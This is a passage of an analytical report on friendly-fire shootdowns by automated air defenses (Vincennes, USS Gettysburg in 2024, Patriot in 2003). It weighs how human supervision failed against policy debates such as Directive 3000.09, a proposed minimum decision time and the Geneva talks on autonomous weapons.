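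Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF range gate follow a selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending", and recommended more work on fitting the displays to the people who used them. After seeing a mock-up, he thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. But he also wrote that Aegis had performed as designed. Neither man mentioned APL, which had originated the concept of the Aegis Display System, in his comments on the displays.

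The dispute over track numbers is harder to settle. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and the Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks and adopted 4131. That freed 4474, which soon reappeared on the link as the number for an American aircraft more than 100 miles away.

Rogers later argued that this had misled his crew. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, sets out Rogers's account. Aegis did not alert operators when it changed a number. As the airliner approached 20 miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed in the number and read out data for a Navy A-6 attack plane, which was accelerating and descending.

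The tapes confirm part of this. At 10:22 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and saw an aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit, but the ship's report after the engagement gave its speed as 445 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but Rogers's complaint was about the reuse of 4474.

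Dotterway concluded that the data supported Rogers and that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed. Her case is good for a single wrong reading but weaker for the repeated reports of a descent more than a minute later, when the coordinator's console still displayed the right aircraft. Investigators could not recover the actions taken at Rogers's console, and Dotterway's account of the question about 4474 rests on interviews with him. Confusion over the number may have caused the first error, and stress may explain why it persisted.

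### Would automatic rules have held fire?

Scharre argues that well-written automatic rules would not have fired on the airliner. Fogarty similarly wrote that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the computer's information. The recorded track was climbing inside a civilian airway and carried no military code. It was almost 4,000 meters up when the ship fired, so a rule for wave-skimming missiles, like the previous section's hypothetical rule with a 300-meter ceiling, would have excluded it on altitude alone.

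The track's assigned identity would not have protected the airliner. Standing orders required ships to label every track that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator had done so before anyone mentioned an F-14. Until Crist ordered a correction to that guidance, a rule based on the label would have started by assuming that every departing Iranian airliner was an enemy.

Whether the rule would have spared the airliner therefore depends on the threat it was meant to stop. The Navy had warned Rogers about fighters carrying bombs or missiles and about suicide attacks by aircraft that looked normal. Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and the airliner was flying at about 380. A rule to fire on assumed enemies closing on the ship at that speed and at medium altitude would have included the airliner, unless it also required a descent or a military code. Scharre could reply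 that this would be a bad rule for a gulf full of airliners, and that testing it against ordinary traffic would have exposed the problem. That is fair, but it comes close to defining a well-written rule as one that spares airliners.

Stored rules can also behave unexpectedly. A rule active on Vincennes was supposed to alert the crew to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. The airliner flew through that zone, but the tapes show that no track triggered an alert, and Fogarty's findings do not explain why.

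The report does not identify which missile-firing setting was in use, and censors blacked out the first entry in its section on combat doctrine. But the recorded button presses rule out Auto-Special for this shot. After Rogers turned the key, one operator still had to select the Standard Missile, and another had to assign a guidance radar, get spoken confirmation and press a button to authorize firing.

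### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Gettysburg was responsible for air defense for the group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the evening of December 21, 2024, the group's aircraft attacked the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) takes its sequence of events from the 152-page investigation that the Navy released in redacted form in December 2025.

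The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. As the aircraft returned, the cruiser's team came to believe that all of them had landed.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed during the return and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. TWZ adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, restoring it only shortly before the engagement. A radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets on their way to the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

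Gettysburg began firing at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, early on December 22 in the Red Sea. It launched one Standard Missile-2 at each of two Super Hornets within about a minute. The first crew saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. The ship had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

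### Why the fighters appeared as unknown

Several independent ways of recognizing a friendly aircraft had become unreliable. The IFF system sometimes displayed old replies or failed to display Mode 5, the encrypted military mode. It also sometimes failed to match its replies with tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, the radar-sharing network that APL conceived. Published accounts do not identify which component caused the mismatch, and none assigns fault to APL.

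Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange tracks, had been failing for weeks. It was down for about three hours on the night of the shootdown but returned more than two hours before the missiles launched. Task & Purpose also lists defects in the function that reports the precise positions and identities of friendly units. These faults explain the wrong label, but nobody questioned it, even though investigators found other data that should have identified the fighters as friendly, according to The Washington Times. The crew had also not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

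The ship and the carrier group also had little practice together. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it took no part in planning the attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group. This summary leaves out the equipment faults, and so makes the shootdown look more like a purely human failure than the investigation does.

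No published account gives the firing setting. The investigators treated the engagement as the captain's decision, which suggests that he ordered the shots. But the ship could have been in Auto-Special, because a captain can still choose when to enable the weapons in that setting. An automatic rule would have used the same wrong identity. Whether it would have fired depends on the aircraft's speed, height and course, which the published accounts do not give.

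### The verdict and the repairs

The investigators concluded that Hodges had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense (2025) and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quote the verdict as "neither reasonable nor prudent", while TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". The first version is probably correct, since two outlets have it, but the meaning is nearly the same.

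Breaking Defense reports that the investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not speaking up and relying too much on the ship's technology. The regional fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. Hodges left his command in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, though some reports say only that the Navy relieved him, which sounds like a punishment. The Navy says it held people accountable but has not published how.

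The IFF fault affected the wider surface fleet, which makes it harder to blame the mistaken engagement on poor maintenance aboard Gettysburg alone. More than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and a Navy officer told reporters that these operations had revealed risky faults in Aegis software. TWZ reports 15 new training initiatives led by the Navy's surface and mine warfare center, in addition to the more than $55 million spent on correcting Aegis.

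## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the debate on human control

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defense against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Each time, the computer had reported an incoming missile that did not exist. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg made the decision to fire, so the Patriot cases are better evidence of what can go wrong when a crew leaves more of that decision to a machine.

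### A mode designed for nuclear war

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorize any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the prime contractor's engineers telling him that the designers had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American defense against long-range ballistic missiles to enter service. Once Safeguard's crew had permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to classify.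 He also describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, because operators had few ways to influence the computer's choices once they had switched it on.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. How many Scuds Patriot stopped is still in dispute, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. Over the following years, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them.

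### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions and so would have threatened the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. Its rules allowed it to fire in self-defense, and it destroyed the aircraft.

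The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide. It found that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, regardless of which ones Iraq might possess. An aircraft descending toward the radar could meet them. The board also thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed without the pilots knowing. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

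It is not entirely clear how automatic this shot was. The British board describes a crew deciding whether to engage, whereas Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were already using the automatic mode. If this battery was in that mode, the crew was deciding whether to stop the launch.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

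On April 2, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot under pressure. With the launchers ready and a qualifying track on the screen, the system fired.

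The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by collision. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and found the F/A-18. Hawley does not believe the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, with some justification, since the director did not mean to fire and the crews' screens showed a ballistic missile. But the standby order, which was supposed to guarantee a deliberate human decision, gave a single command two meanings.

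### Two mistakes in 11 engagements

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that IFF had performed poorly and that air-defense units did not share a good enough picture of the sky. It also criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control.

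Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 engagements. He describes all 11 as engagements of ballistic missiles, which cannot be right, because by his own account the battery that shot down the Tornado thought it was defending itself against an anti-radiation missile. His total does match the board's count of nine ballistic missiles if the two aircraft are added.

Almost a fifth of the engagements were therefore mistakes, though this does not mean that the system misjudged a fifth of the aircraft it saw. Suppose that each of *N* friendly flights has a probability *f* of drawing a mistaken engagement and that Patriot also engages *M* real missiles. The expected share of mistakes is then roughly

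*Nf* / (*Nf* + *M*).

An error rate of one in 20,500 over 41,000 flights gives two mistaken engagements. If Patriot also engaged nine enemy missiles, the mistakes make up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. With 900 missiles and the same error rate, the share would be 0.2 percent. The calculation is crude, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery, but it shows why logic borrowed from Safeguard, whose designers expected large numbers of enemy warheads, fitted Iraq so badly.

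### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory led the study that followed.

Hawley concluded that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. They trusted the system without knowing when it was likely to be wrong. They trained mostly through rote drills, qualified by completing the steps correctly, and had little practice with ambiguous cases. Hawley calls the result brittle, the word engineers use for software that fails in situations its designers did not foresee. The crew and the computer therefore had the same weakness, so neither could reliably catch the other's errors.

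More training would help, but Hawley doubts it would be enough. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Their attention drifts, they lose track of the situation, and when something odd happens they need time to work out what is going on before they can intervene sensibly. They also get less practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over. Hawley says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of job, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to demand that people reliably supervise a complex automated system.

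Hawley's evidence is limited because he is an insider whose own warnings went unheeded, and because *Patriot Wars* is a personal account that gives no error rates for well-trained and badly trained crews. But the Army's later experience supports him. The Army changed the chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It did not substantially lengthen the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that similar mistakes kept happening in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

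The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements in the field, made a blunter change. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this procedure, so the restriction protected aircraft but left troops on the ground more exposed. Luckily, no more missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

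He does not want to abolish automatic fire. He argues that crews facing a mass of ballistic missiles could fail just as badly by insisting on approving every step as by trusting the machine too much.

### Scharre's comparison with Aegis

Scharre argues in *Army of None* that the Navy's Aegis crews set rules that make the computer carry out the captain's intent, while the Army's Patriot crews left judgment to the computer.

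The designs support this, since Patriot's automatic mode, as Hawley describes it, gave its operators little of the choice an Aegis captain has over which tracks the system may fire at. Hawley also thinks organizations matter as much as equipment. He says people run dangerous systems reliably in air traffic control, on nuclear submarines and on aircraft carrier flight decks, but not in Patriot units. Hawley and Scharre's agreement is not independent, however, because Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*.

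The comparison is weaker as a claim about how crews behave in combat, because Scharre's evidence for Aegis came largely from interviews and a simulator demonstration, while the evidence about Patriot came from a war. He also wrote before the Gettysburg shootdown. Scharre could fairly answer that a captain made that decision, but the habit of questioning the machine, which he found at the training center, was missing on the ship during the shootdown.

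### Has air defense already lowered the standard?

The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Many campaigners and governments want a treaty to require such control over autonomous weapons, and they often treat existing air defenses as an acceptable case. Bode and Watts (2021) disagree in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defense systems and looked closely at four systems involved in mistaken shootdowns, including Patriot and the Aegis system on Vincennes.

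Bode and Watts argue that militaries automated one task after another until operators were watching the system rather than controlling it. Governments never openly decided that this was acceptable, but practice made it normal, and diplomats now risk writing the same low standard into law. In their view, operators have meaningful control at the moment of firing only if they understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to fail and what is happening around them, and if they can scrutinize the machine's choice.

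The F/A-18 case fits these conditions closely. The tactical director did not realize what his order would cause, and neither he nor the crews had an accurate picture of the airspace. Iran Air 655 fits less well, because the crew made mistakes while the computers worked correctly.

The study's method is also open to a fair objection, since four systems chosen because they were involved in disasters cannot show how often supervised air defense works properly, or how many people would have died without it. Bode and Watts can reply that their claim is about what governments have come to accept, so the frequency of accidents matters less. American policy partly supports them, since it treats such defensive systems more leniently than other autonomous weapons.

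### Directive 3000.09

That policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override, so it covers Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special mode.

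The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive waives this review for operator-supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment. Aegis and Patriot belong in this category when used for their intended purpose.

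Despite the exemption, supervised defenses still need realistic testing and trained operators, and their displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. The tactical director in April 2003 would have benefited from such a display. But the directive requires only that the military reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and the military decides what is acceptable.

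Horowitz (2025) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. His Pentagon office rewrote the policy directive, and the drafters deliberately left the phrase out. They wanted a person to make an informed decision before force is used, but that decision can come well before the shot. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range. When too many threats arrive at once, an operator switches it to automatic, and that decision counts as the human judgment. Horowitz adds that the US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many ordinary guided weapons receive.

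He is right about the text, but the F/A-18 case shows how much his argument depends on the word "informed". Before the shot, someone had put the batteries in automatic mode and someone ordered the launchers to ready. Both were human decisions, but neither was a decision to fire. Hawley describes the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control", which developers considered satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console.

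On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as part of a push to speed up military use of AI. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire, and asked how the new text would prevent it. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revised directive.

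### A minimum time to decide

Another approach is to make human approval the default, with agreed exceptions. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed this. Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. Developers would also have to document how their systems fail before winning a contract.

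ARI says that people can hardly grasp a situation in less than three seconds and gain little from having more than seven. One of its two sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task is quite different from operating an air-defense console. The paper also states that the Tornado's crew had less than ten seconds and cites Hawley, but *Patriot Wars* does not contain that figure, and the British board estimated about a minute. If the board was right, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing for the Tornado. The minimum might have helped the F/A-18 if the display had announced that a launch was coming, because the tactical director would have learned what his order meant in time to withdraw it.

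Much of ARI's evidence that supervision fails comes from Patriot, yet Patriot and Aegis would probably be exempt from the rule as time-critical defenses. ARI can reasonably answer that its main concern is the spread of automatic targeting from air defense to ground combat and cities. Those systems would use machine learning, whose errors are harder to predict than those of fixed rules, and a delay of a few seconds in those settings would often do little harm. ARI also concedes that time alone does not give an operator real control.

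Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, likewise argues that no single safeguard is enough. He considers how different rules would have altered eight cases between 1988 and 2025, and recommends combining named responsibility, independent audits and stricter thresholds for riskier uses.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In October 2026 the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that language on human control and protection had disappeared from the draft text after three years of work. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) explained beforehand that the states would meet again in Geneva from November 16 to 20 to consider what could form the basis of an agreement. At the meeting, they did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate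 to negotiate a binding treaty, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) publicly regretted this failure.

Two weeks later, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again argued for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would presumably not cover Aegis or Patriot, since both are designed to shoot at missiles and aircraft, although some of those aircraft carry people.
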